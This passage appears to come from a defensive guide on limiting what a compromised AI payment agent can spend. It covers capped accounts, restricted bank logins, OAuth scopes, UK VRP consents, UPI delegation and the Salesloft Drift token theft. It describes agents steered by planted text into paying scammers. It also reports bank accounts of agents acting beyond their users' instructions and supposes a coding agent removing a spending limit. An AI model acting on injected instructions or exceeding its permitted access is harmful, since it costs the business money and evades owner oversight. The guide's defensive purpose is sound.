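Nacha's rules don't require anyone to screen each payment before it goes out. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics (Fraud Monitoring Phase 2)* acknowledges that checking before processing gives the best chance of preventing fraud. But Nacha chose a risk-based approach, which lets banks and businesses focus on the payments they consider riskiest and exempt those with very low risk, though they can't skip monitoring entirely. Nacha's 2023 proposal would have required a "commercially reasonable" detection system. The final version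 calls for "processes and procedures" and explicitly allows monitoring after processing. It doesn't change the rules on who bears a loss.

So a bank that follows the rules may discover a bad payment only after sending it. It can then contact the recipient's bank, which must now also look for suspicious deposits, such as an unusually large payment into a new account. The recipient's bank can delay access to the money or return it. This could help the firm if a steered agent paid a scammer's recently opened account.

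The rules fit other agent failures less well. False pretenses means someone has misrepresented their identity, their authority or who owns the receiving account. If an agent misreads an invoice and overpays a real supplier, no fraudster is involved. A bank may notice the unusual amount, but the rules target fraud, and banks' systems may have trouble recognizing what an agent is doing. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reports two industry leaders' view that banks did not design their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

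### An account with $5,000 in it

The controls so far depend on someone choosing the right settings for each rail, but an account balance limits every rail at once. The firm could open a second account for the agent, put $5,000 in it, and give the agent no access to the operating account. A compromised agent might send a wire, an instant transfer and an ACH payment within a minute, but the total couldn't exceed $5,000. In the worst-case sum, M for bank transfers falls from $250,000 to $5,000.

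As with a prepaid card, this works only if no other money can flow in. The firm should refuse overdrafts, including overdraft protection that draws on the operating account, and turn off automatic top-ups. Customers shouldn't pay into the account either. The agent's login must not show the operating account, or the agent could refill its own account with an internal transfer, which even a European bank may allow without a fresh approval. Keeping the agent's account at a different bank makes this mistake harder. The account should also have a full debit block and a check block, since no outsider needs to draw on it.

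Ant International, a payments company, is selling a version of this idea, which PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes as a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) takes the opposing view, calling it a mistake to assume that agents need money of their own. A company with 200 agents would tie up $1 million by giving each one $5,000, so it has good reason to prefer permissions on shared funds. A small firm with one agent would tie up only $5,000, which seems reasonable because the account balance still limits what the agent can spend when someone gets a permission wrong.

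The agent's account is too small to cover the firm's $40,000 of monthly supplier payments, so the firm has to divide them. Suppose 20 of the 30 invoices are small and total $4,500. The agent can pay those from its own account. It prepares the other ten, which total $35,500, or 89% of the money, for the owner to review and release from the operating account under dual approval.

Each month the owner reads the list of the agent's payments and tops the account up to $5,000 by hand. A standing monthly transfer would save a few minutes, but it could give another $5,000 to an agent that had gone wrong without anyone noticing.

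Losses on the agent's card still count toward the firm's $10,000 loss limit. With a live check that approves purchases one at a time, a two-day compromise at the end of a month could cost the firm $4,600 on the card. The $5,000 in the agent's account brings the total to $9,600, which leaves room for two wrong debits of $150 each from the electricity company. Without the live check, the firm could lose $6,900 on the card and $11,900 in total, so it should keep only $3,000 in the agent's account and top it up more often.

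Both totals assume that the owner checks the ten large payments properly. If the owner releases whatever the agent has prepared, another $35,500 could go to the wrong accounts.

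## Giving an agent access to a bank account

The firm's plan for supplier payments requires a bank that will let an agent log in. The agent pays small invoices from an account holding $5,000 and prepares large ones for the owner to release. In October 2026, several of the largest US banks said they would restrict outside agents in customers' accounts, so the owner has to decide how the agent will get access before deciding what it may do in the account.

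Sharing the owner's password is the weakest arrangement. A business can instead create a separate user with restricted rights, or give the agent read-only access to account data. In some countries, an owner can also give a payment consent, a standing permission with limits that the bank enforces.

### The owner's password

An agent with the owner's password looks like the owner to the bank. The bank may notice an unfamiliar device or very fast clicking, but neither is strong evidence of an agent. In *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026), one bank executive says the bank struggles to tell agents apart or to know whether a customer authorized one.

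The bank can therefore refuse only transactions it would also refuse from the owner, such as a transfer above the account's daily limit, so the firm's possible loss rises back to $250,000. The login may also let the agent add payees, edit the debit filter or create users.

An agent may still have access to the account after the password is changed. The owner should change the password on a device the agent has never used, sign out all other sessions, and check which phone number and email address receive the bank's codes. The owner should then look for new payees, extra users, connected apps and scheduled payments, because these can remain after the password changes. If the agent has already changed the password, the owner needs to phone the bank.

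A stored password is a risk even if the agent behaves well, since a thief who breaks into the provider's systems could use it. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its marketplace in September because the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Keverenge's *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (2026) describes an October email in which the bank asked customers not to give AI assistants their usernames or passwords. The bank warned that it could hold them responsible for what an agent then did, subject to consumer protections.

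### What the banks reported in October

That email followed two weeks of announcements. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank wouldn't let just any outside agent into its systems. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) adds that the bank already blocks some services that use customers' shared passwords and let agents move money. JPMorgan also said it was working on a safer way to support agents.

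Bank of America said the next day that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorizes. Citi doesn't let third-party agents log into customer accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

On October 22, Mills reported for Axios that major US banks were detecting unauthorized agents inside customer accounts, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Mills wrote that some agents had attempted actions that seemed independent of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted bank call centers. Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as banks trying to contain the risk but, as EconoTimes points out, didn't say that each had confirmed an incident. Reuters could not immediately verify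 the account.

Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. The bank's spokesperson said it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." Both statements could be true, because a bank can block agents as a precaution, and an agent may not count as rogue if a customer willingly gave it a password.

Much of what Mills describes is probably this ordinary kind of password sharing. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), that in many cases customers had given a password to an agent the bank hadn't vetted, against the bank's terms of service. In those cases, "unauthorized" means that the customer had agreed to the access but the bank hadn't.

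Mills's report is good evidence that agents were logging in with customers' passwords, but weaker evidence that they exceeded their instructions. His sources said that many banks can't determine whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so it isn't clear how they identified the cases in which nobody had. The report also doesn't give the number of accounts involved or the amount lost. Finding out how often agents exceeded their instructions would take further investigation.

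A bank's call center may accept instructions that its website would refuse, so the owner should keep security answers and any telephone PIN where the agent can't read them. The owner should also ask whether the bank can turn off payments by phone, or call back on a known number before making one.

Registering agents might help banks identify them. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) suggests that digital identities and better management of agents could address many of the problems. A digital identity would show the bank whose agent was making a request, but not whether someone had manipulated the agent, so the bank would still need to limit what a registered agent could do.

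### A separate user on a business account

Many banks let a business create extra users for its online banking, each with their own login. The administrator typically chooses which accounts each user can see, whether they can view, prepare or release payments, which payment rails they can use, and how much they can send per day. Banks built these settings for bookkeepers and assistants.

The bank can now tell the agent's actions from the owner's. It can refuse a payment from an account the agent isn't authorized to use, a payment over the agent's limit, or a payment that another user hasn't yet released. The administrator can end the agent's access by disabling its user profile, without affecting anyone else's login. Payments the agent has scheduled may still go out, so somebody needs to cancel them separately.

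The firm needs two of these users. One can send ACH payments to approved payees from the $5,000 account and can't see the operating account. The other can prepare payments from the operating account but can't release them. The bank should treat internal transfers as payments that need release, so that the agent can't refill its own account.

A daily limit of $1,000 on the first user would let the agent pay its $4,500 of small invoices over five days. A two-day compromise can span three calendar days, so the agent could send at most $3,000 from that account before someone disabled its login.

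The bank might not allow any of this. Bank of America's statement was about consumer deposits, but Citi's policy covers logins to customer accounts, and a business agreement may require every user to be a named person. The firm should ask its bank in writing whether software may use a restricted login. It shouldn't register the agent as a made-up employee, because that would mislead the bank about who is acting and could weaken the firm's position in a dispute.

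If the bank refuses the agent access, the agent can still do most of the same work. It prepares a payment file in the accounting software, and a person checks, uploads and releases it. The agent then has no bank login to misuse. Small payments from the account can no longer go out unattended, but the agent can still use its capped card for whatever the firm pays by card.

### Read-only access

Most banks already offer, or are moving toward, a better option than sharing a login with an agent that only needs to see balances or match payments to invoices. The customer signs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share, and the bank gives the app an access token instead of the password. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have long had this kind of access, and Citi still permits it through certain providers.

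An agent often gets access to a bank account through a company such as Plaid, which links apps to banks. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents that businesses run through the AI company Sierra. If a customer asks one of these agents about refinancing a loan, for example, the agent can request permission to connect the customer's bank account during the conversation.

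The bank can see which company is asking and which accounts the customer agreed to share. It can refuse any other request, including instructions to pay, which the connection doesn't accept. The customer ends access by disconnecting the app, though the company may keep data it has already copied.

Read-only access can still lead to a payment, because the shared data may include the account and routing numbers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that third parties can use data obtained this way to initiate payments. A steered agent could use the numbers to set up an ACH debit from the account, so any account the firm shares needs a debit filter. The firm can also ask whether the connection can omit the numbers or replace them with a substitute that works for only one company.

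The label "read-only" can also mislead. Some services collect data by screen scraping, which means logging in with the customer's password and copying what the bank's website displays. Such a service may promise only to read data, but the password lets it do much more, and the bank can't enforce the promise. A customer can usually recognize screen scraping because the service asks for the password in its own form or chat, whereas a proper connection sends the customer to the bank's page.

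Even a proper connection gives the agent information that it could leak. An agent steered by an attacker could pass on the firm's balance and the names of its suppliers, which would help a scammer write a convincing fake invoice. The firm should connect only the accounts that the agent needs for its work.

### Whether customers should be able to delegate

The banks' case is strongest on password sharing. If a bank can't tell the owner from the agent, it can't apply a limit meant for the agent, yet it may have to investigate and perhaps refund payments that go wrong. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and says it is working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. In a statement reported by ABA Banking Journal (2025), the American Bankers Association asked for clear liability rules, the freedom to safeguard data, and an end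 to screen scraping.

Banks also have money at stake. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who compared the average interest rate of 0.1% on US checking accounts with the 3.3% to 5% available elsewhere. On $10,000 of idle cash, that is $10 a year against at least $330. The article also reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on those deposits would cost them roughly $47 billion a year.

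Slok's concern goes beyond bank profits, because banks use these cheap deposits to make loans. But it applies to agents that work well, so it doesn't support the safety argument. A rule that stopped compromised agents and let customers move their own savings would address the banks' stated fear about security without solving the deposit problem.

People already delegate their finances to bookkeepers and apps, and consumer groups argue that customers should decide who sees their data. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) and an allied group warned that without a lasting national rule, private deals between banks and data companies would undermine competition and prolong screen scraping. FinRegLab (2025), a research organization, called customer-directed data transfers pivotal to innovation and competition. These arguments concern access to data, so they support read-only connections more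 directly than they support letting an agent make payments.

The two camps agree that screen scraping should end, but they disagree, mainly about who sets the terms for its replacement and who pays. JPMorgan disputed these questions with Plaid in 2025, after finding that only 13% of data requests came from customers making transactions, and Plaid eventually agreed to pay for access.

### The US open-banking rule

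Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) completed a rule to implement it in October 2024. The rule would require banks to share a customer's data with a company the customer authorized, generally without charging for it. Consent would last at most a year, and the company could use the data only as reasonably necessary to provide the service the customer requested, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB reopens its open banking rule for comment* explains.

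The CFPB's open banking rule "exists on paper, but not in practice," according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026). The CFPB announced in August 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and on October 29 a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing it until the new rulemaking is complete, according to Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*. The rule's original first deadline, April 1, 2026, has passed.

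In August 2026 the CFPB sent a replacement proposal to the White House for review, which ordinarily takes up to 90 days. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the proposal's contents weren't yet public. The proposal may let banks charge for access. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, citing Bloomberg, describes a possible compromise that would allow fees only after a number of free requests.

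For agents, the most important question is who can act as a consumer's "representative." According to Saul Ewing's *Open Call*, the CFPB has asked whether the term should cover only those with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. A company that offers an AI agent might not want to accept that duty, so a narrow definition could leave its customers without a right to connect the agent to their accounts. A broader definition would still need some way to hold the company responsible for its agent's actions.

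Neither version would solve the firm's problem, since the law protects consumers and the firm is a business. Section 1033 also concerns data, so restoring the 2024 rule wouldn't oblige a bank to accept payments from an agent. For now, customers depend on their bank's agreements with companies such as Plaid. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* reports that many banks have made such agreements while the rule is frozen and others have waited. Courts may end up addressing the gap. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

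Until a rule limits how long consent lasts, the owner should set a yearly reminder to review connected apps and remove any the firm no longer uses.

### Britain's variable recurring payments

Britain's variable recurring payment (VRP) consent was designed for ordinary apps but would suit an agent fairly well. With it, a customer lets a regulated payment company start a series of payments of different amounts from the customer's bank account, within limits that the bank checks.

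The payment company sends the proposed limits to the bank, and the customer approves them in the bank's own app. After that the company can start payments without a fresh approval each time. These are push payments from the customer's bank, which compares each one with the stored consent and rejects any that doesn't fit. Britain's open-banking standard provides these limits:

| Part of the consent | What the customer can fix |
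|---|---|
| Amount per payment | A maximum for any single payment |
| Total per period | A maximum per day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year |
| Start of each period | Either the calendar or the date of the consent |
| Payee | The account that receives the money |
| Duration | A start date and an end date |

Suppose an owner consents to payments of up to £200 each and £500 per week in total, all to one supplier's account. The bank would refuse a payment of £640, or one to any other account, whatever instructions the agent had read. The bank can identify the payment company and the consent, so the owner can cancel just that consent through the bank or the company and keep using online banking as before.

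If an agent is compromised for two days that span a weekly reset, it could send the supplier £1,000, and the owner would have to ask for the money back. As with a payment mandate, the owner should read the limits on the bank's screen before approving the consent, in case the agent drafted it for £5,000.

Few agents could use variable recurring payments (VRPs) for general shopping. Britain's competition authority required the country's nine largest current-account providers to support VRPs for "sweeping," or moving money between a customer's own accounts. Paying businesses this way depends on commercial agreements. UK Payments Initiative, a company the industry set up in 2025 to run a scheme for these payments, planned to begin with payees such as utilities, government bodies and financial firms.

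Sweeping covers the transfer that worries American banks. An agent could watch a customer's current account and move spare cash to their savings account at another bank, up to £500 at a time and £1,000 a month. If somebody compromised the agent, the money would still go to the customer's own savings, so the customer might miss a rent payment but wouldn't lose the £1,000.

### Delegated payments in India

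India's version began as a feature for families called UPI Circle. Since 2024, it has let account holders on UPI, the country's instant payment system, delegate payments to as many as five other people, such as a parent or a household employee. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, set the limits itself.

With full delegation, the delegate can pay up to ₹5,000 at a time and ₹15,000 (less than $200) a month without asking again. With partial delegation, the delegate can only start a payment, which the account holder completes with a PIN. In either case, UPI can distinguish the delegate from the account holder, and the account holder can withdraw the delegation without changing the PIN.

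If an agent were the delegate under full delegation, a compromise that spanned a monthly reset could cost ₹30,000. The low national cap helps because an owner can't set it too high by mistake. Under partial delegation, limiting losses depends on the account holder reading each request and keeping the PIN off any device the agent controls. The caps apply to amounts, so the owner should ask whether the app can also restrict payees.

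UPI Circle is designed for a delegate who is a person with a phone and a UPI app, so an owner can't assume that an agent can be the delegate. In October 2025, NPCI, OpenAI and the Indian payments company Razorpay announced a separate pilot for shopping and paying by UPI inside ChatGPT. Another UPI feature, Reserve Pay, lets a customer set money aside for one merchant to draw on over several purchases. This suits a shopping agent better than general delegation because a bad order can't cost more than the reserved amount.

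### The limits a compromised agent would still meet

The table applies the examples above to an agent that goes wrong for two days and sends as much as it can.

| Access | Limits it would still meet | Most it could send |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's password | The account balance and the bank's own transfer limits | $250,000 |
| Restricted business users | Approved payees, $1,000 a day, and a person's release of larger payments | $3,000, plus any prepared payments that the owner releases unread |
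| Read-only connection | No payments through the connection; a debit filter against misuse of the account number | Nothing directly; without the filter, whatever outside companies pull |
| British VRP consent | One payee, £200 per payment, £500 per week | £1,000 |
| UPI Circle, full delegation | ₹5,000 per payment, ₹15,000 per month | ₹30,000 |

These amounts hold only if the agent has no other way in, such as a banking password saved in its browser.

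## Narrowing OAuth permissions

A read-only bank connection gives an agent an access token instead of the owner's password. The token comes from OAuth, the standard way for a user to let one program act in their account at another company. The firm's agent will probably hold several of these tokens even if it never logs in to a bank, because it needs to read invoices. Many accounting programs can also send payments. The permissions the owner approved when connecting the agent mostly determine what it could do with each token if it were compromised.

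### From consent to access token

Suppose the firm's accounting software can pay suppliers from its bank account, and the owner wants to connect the agent to it.

1. The agent's software opens the accounting company's own page in the owner's browser and passes along a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The owner signs in on that page, reads the list and approves it.
3. The accounting company sends a one-time code to the agent's software, which exchanges the code for an access token.
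4. The agent's software attaches the token to every request, such as one for the latest invoices.
5. The accounting software checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and refuses the request otherwise.

Each permission on the list is an OAuth scope, a label on the token for one kind of action. The agent's token might carry two scopes, `invoices:read` and `payments:create`. If the agent tried to delete a supplier, the accounting software should reject the request, because neither scope covers that action.

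The agent can't add a scope to its own token, whatever text it has read, but it can ask for one. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), a service that refuses a request for lack of a scope should name the missing scope, and the agent's software should then normally ask the user for a new token that includes it. This lets an agent start with few permissions. But an agent steered by text it has read can trigger the same request, and a busy owner might approve `payments:create` for an agent that only needs to report on last month's invoices. The owner should check what the agent was doing when a request is unexpected.

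### Why "create payments" isn't a spending limit

The accounting software checks the `payments:create` scope only against the kind of action, so the scope doesn't limit the amount, the payee or the number of payments. The same scope allows a $90 payment to the electricity company, a $115,000 payment to a paper supplier and 40 payments to an account nobody at the firm recognizes. This route has no C in the worst-case sum. If the accounting software draws on the operating account, M is $250,000, unless the accounting company or the bank applies its own limit.

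Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023) also argue in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that scopes are good enough for a request to read someone's profile, but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant.

A scope's name can also mislead. `payments:write` might only let an agent save drafts at one company but let it send money at another. Some companies arrange scopes in a hierarchy, so that an `admin` scope includes all the others. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns developers against catch-all scopes, and against changing what a scope permits without marking the change. An owner can't prevent either practice, so it's worth reading the company's description of each scope before approving it.

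### A request for one payment

RFC 9396 (Lodderstedt et al.) adds an `authorization_details` field to the OAuth request. The agent's software uses this field to describe exactly what it wants to do. The standard's main example is a bank transfer of €123.50, which the table compares with an ordinary scope.

| Field | In the example | With only `payments:create` |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | A payment; this determines which other fields the request may contain | A payment |
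| `actions` | Start the payment, check its status, cancel it | Start payments |
| `locations` | The web address of one payment service | Any service that accepts the token |
| `instructedAmount` | €123.50 | Any amount |
| `creditorName` | Merchant A | Any payee |
| `creditorAccount` | One account number | Any account |
| `remittanceInformationUnstructured` | A reference for the merchant | Any reference |

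The consent page can now show the owner the amount and the payee. Once the owner approves, the bank's payment service reads the approved details from the token or requests them from the server that issued it. The service can then refuse a payment that doesn't match, such as one for €1,235 or one to Merchant B.

The server must also reject any request that contains a field it doesn't recognize. If the firm's software added its own limit, such as `maxPayments`, to a bank's request type, a bank that didn't support that field would have to reject the whole request rather than ignore the limit and approve the rest.

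A detailed request can still leave out an important limit. The €123.50 example doesn't limit the number of payments, and its token lasts an hour. If a bank let the agent reuse the approval, ten payments would come to €1,235, so the firm should ask whether each approval works only once. Another example from Lodderstedt and colleagues permits withdrawals in US dollars from a named account without specifying an amount.

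Permissions within one request can also combine too broadly, because each entry allows every action it lists on every type of data it lists. Suppose the firm wants its agent to read the supplier list and write payment drafts. If its software lists "read" and "write" as actions and "suppliers" and "drafts" as data in a single entry, the agent can also write to the supplier list. It could then change a supplier's bank details, which is what a scammer would want. Using one entry for reading suppliers and another for writing drafts avoids this.

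The request normally passes through the user's browser, where an agent operating the browser might alter it. The agent's software can sign the request so that the bank detects any change, or send it directly to the bank beforehand to prevent one. The bank has to return the details it granted, though it may omit some values. Ordinary software should compare the returned details with the order before the agent gets the token.

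### Support in 2026

Rich Authorization Requests became a proposed internet standard in May 2023, but using them to connect to a new company can still take some work. Each company defines its own request types and fields, and the standard doesn't give software a way to look up those definitions, so developers have to agree on them separately. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a June draft by an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes a format for publishing the definitions.

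The February version of the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) also proposes an error message for requests with too little detail. The service could include details in the error that are ready for the agent's software to use. This would be convenient, but the firm's software should compare those details with the order before requesting approval. In one of the AP2 demonstrations, a $50 request became an $80 limit because the agent's software copied figures from the merchant's price tool.

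MCP's main specification doesn't list RFC 9396 among the OAuth standards it builds on, so an agent that connects through MCP will usually get ordinary scopes. Optional extensions can add other methods.

A developer can check whether a service supports detailed requests by looking in its OAuth settings, which should list the types it accepts under `authorization_details_types_supported`. If the list includes "payment_initiation" or something similar, the firm can ask which limits that type includes. For repeated payments, a bank payment consent with a weekly or monthly cap may suit an agent better than a request for a single payment.

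### What protects a token from thieves

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy. OAuth has several defenses against token theft, and providers often mention them when customers ask about agent security.

If an access token expires after an hour, a thief who finds it in last week's log can't use it. But the agent's software often has a refresh token too, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the owner again. A thief who steals both can keep getting new access tokens. Some servers reduce this risk by issuing a new refresh token at each use and canceling the old one.

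Binding a token to a secret key prevents anyone without the key from using a copy of the token. The program that requested the token holds the key and has to prove this with each request. In one common method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the program does this by signing a short proof.

With an audience restriction, a token works at only one service, and every other service must refuse it. If the agent gets a token for a price-comparison tool that turns out to be dishonest, the tool can't use that token at the accounting company, because the token names the tool's address. The restriction doesn't help if the agent gives the tool the token meant for the accounting company.

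Revocation cancels a token once someone notices a problem, but it doesn't recall payments the agent has already sent. It also may not take effect at once, because some services check only the token's contents, not whether the server has revoked it. The firm should ask how long a revoked token might still work.

These defenses do very little against a compromised agent, because it is the token's rightful holder. Its software has the key, sends the token to the right service and renews it on time. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, acknowledges that key binding is undermined when an attacker corrupts the client software. An attacker who steers the agent doesn't need to corrupt the software, because the agent can tell it to send a payment and it will sign the request as usual.

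Token lifetimes can still help if the owner controls renewal. The firm pays its suppliers once a month, so the owner could approve `payments:create` for one hour on payment day, without a refresh token. An agent that went wrong on any other day would have no permission to pay. The amount it could pay during that hour would still need a limit.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens against hundreds of companies. The tokens came from Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers had access to the GitHub account of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens.

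*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from Salesforce ran from August 8 to at least August 18. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, and used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20.

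That was too late for the internet company Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift to let website visitors contact it. On August 12, an attacker with a stolen credential apparently listed every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account. On August 17, the attacker took just over three minutes to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases, which included 104 Cloudflare access tokens. Cloudflare found no sign that the tokens had been misused, and replaced them. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on August 23.

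Narrower permissions could have made the stolen tokens much less useful, though they wouldn't have prevented the theft. A chatbot that passes on a visitor's question needs to create a record and perhaps look up that visitor, but it shouldn't need to export every customer's support cases. If the token had only allowed creating cases, a thief could have filled Cloudflare's account with junk but not copied existing cases. A chatbot that answers questions from past cases would need broader access, so limiting how many records it can read per day would help more than narrowing its OAuth scope.

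Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside app the least access it needs and never to connect one through an administrator's account. The choice of account matters because an app's access often depends on the permissions of the user who connected it as well as on the scopes of its token.

Okta, which sells identity software, also used Drift, and attackers tried to use one of Okta's tokens. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says they were blocked by a Salesforce setting that accepts connections only from listed network addresses. Okta found that many other software companies don't offer such a setting. It also recommends DPoP, which ties each token to a key, because the thieves then couldn't have used the tokens from their own machines. That protection would have failed if they had also taken the keys. The thieves had been inside the environment where Drift kept its tokens,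 so the keys would have needed separate protection, such as a hardware module.

The attackers were after data, but three minutes would also be enough to send many payments with a token that permits them. Thefts of this kind have continued. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes a similar attack through another software supplier that October. Poireault's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (2026) reports that a June 2026 breach at Klue, a business-intelligence company, affected at least five cybersecurity firms. An owner should therefore expect that someone might someday steal an agent's tokens from its provider, even if the agent itself never goes wrong.

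### The confused deputy

Suppose the firm has a payment tool with a token that lets it pay from every account. An agent that is only allowed to read invoices asks the tool to pay $3,000. The tool checks its own token, which permits payments, and pays. Security specialists call such a tool a confused deputy, meaning a service with wide rights that uses them for a client without those rights. To prevent this, the tool has to check what the requesting agent is allowed to do as well as what its own token permits.

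MCP servers can have this problem because many connect agents to another company's service. Such a server may use one identity at the accounting company for all its agents. After the owner approves that identity once, the accounting company may remember the approval and skip its consent page the next time. An attacker who registers a program with the server and gets the owner to click a link could then gain access without the owner's approval.

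The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 28 version, requires a server in this position to get the user's consent for each newly registered program before contacting the other company. The server's consent page must name the program, list the scopes it requests and show where the tokens will go. That version also discourages the automatic registration that makes the attack possible, though servers may still support it.

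An MCP server must also reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and it mustn't forward the agent's token to another company. To send requests to the accounting company, it needs a separate token from that company. Otherwise an agent might use one token to get around the server's limits, and the accounting company's logs might not show who really sent a request.

OAuth is optional in MCP, so the firm should ask whether a server uses it and follows the July version. Even a server that does both will accept a bad payment request from an agent the owner has approved. If planted text led the agent to make the request, the agent is a confused deputy, because it uses the owner's permissions for whoever wrote that text.

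### Choosing the scopes

The firm can choose scopes for its agent as follows.

1. **List the requests each task needs.** To prepare supplier payments, the agent has to read invoices, read the supplier list and save drafts. It doesn't have to send anything.
2. **Approve the narrowest scope for each request.** The owner should decline any scope that no task needs. If an MCP service doesn't specify which scopes a request requires, the agent's software may ask for every scope on the service's published list, so the first consent page needs a careful look.
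3. **Refuse scopes that could create more access.** These include permission to add suppliers, change bank details, create users or edit approval rules. Access to a mailbox belongs here too if the mailbox receives login codes.
4. **Use separate tokens for reading and paying.** The reading token can last for months, while the owner approves the paying token only when payments are due.
5. **Connect through a restricted user account.** If the owner connects the agent while signed in as an administrator, a broad scope could give it administrator rights.
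6. **Try requests that should fail.** In a test account, a developer can use the reading token to send a $1 payment. MCP's guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks as a common mistake by services, so the developer should also try to open another user's records.

The accounting company may offer only `payments:create`, with no limit on amount or payee. The simplest answer is for the firm to withhold that scope, let the agent save draft payments, and have a person send them. If the agent has to pay unattended, the firm can put its own service between the agent and the accounting company.

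### A small service that holds the wide token

The service is ordinary software with no language model. It keeps the `payments:create` token and accepts only one kind of request from the agent, such as "pay invoice 3107." It looks up the amount and account number in records the agent can't edit, rather than taking them from the agent, and then makes a few checks.

| Check | Limit for the firm's small invoices |
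|---|---|
| Payee | The supplier and account number are on the approved list |
| Purpose | The invoice is in the firm's records, and a person has confirmed it |
| Repeats | Nobody has already paid the invoice |
| Amount | At most $500 per payment |
| Total | At most $1,000 in any 24 hours |

If every check passes, the service sends the payment with its own token. If one fails, it refuses and notifies the owner.

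The $1,000 total equals the daily limit on the agent's bank login, but it doesn't reset at midnight. A compromise of just under 48 hours could therefore cost at most $2,000 instead of $3,000, and that money could go only to approved suppliers with unpaid invoices.

Like the live check on the card, the service has to count each payment before sending it and handle requests one at a time. If the accounting company doesn't reply, the payment may still have gone through, so the service should keep counting it and check its status before trying again. If the service can't reach the firm's records, it should refuse the request.

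The agent must not be able to read the wide token or change the service's code and settings. A firm that also uses a coding agent can easily overlook this, and the coding agent could remove a limit while fixing something else. A person should approve every change to the service. The service must also give each agent its own credential and check which agent is calling, or it could become a confused deputy for the shopping agent.

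Anyone who breaks into the service gets everything the wide token permits. The firm should connect the accounting software to the agent's $5,000 account, not the operating account. It should also have the accounting company accept the token only from the service's network address, if the company can do that. A break-in could then cost the firm $5,000 through this route instead of $250,000.

Somebody has to build and maintain this service. For 20 small payments a month, it's probably cheaper for the owner to release the agent's drafts by hand in the accounting software. The service makes more sense for a firm with a developer on staff and hundreds of payments a month.

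## Setting expense rules and approvals

A service with fixed checks can refuse to pay an unconfirmed invoice, but the person who confirms it still has to know what to look for. Companies developed expense rules for this long before AI agents, because their employees also spend money that isn't theirs. These rules cover questions a bank can't answer, such as whether the firm needed a chair and whether it arrived.

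### From request to payment

Suppose the agent requests a $320 office chair. The firm's finance software first checks that this month's furniture budget has $320 left. It then compares the price with the approval threshold, the amount above which a person must approve the purchase. If the threshold is $200, the request goes to the office manager, because the agent can't approve its own request. Once the chair arrives, whoever opens the box records the delivery.

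When a supplier sends an invoice, the firm has to decide whether it owes the money. The usual test is a three-way match, in which software or a clerk compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record. For example, the firm orders 40 boxes of paper at $25 each, and the supplier delivers 36 but bills for all 40. The $1,000 invoice matches the order, but the delivery record shows only $900 worth of paper, so the firm holds the payment and calls the supplier.

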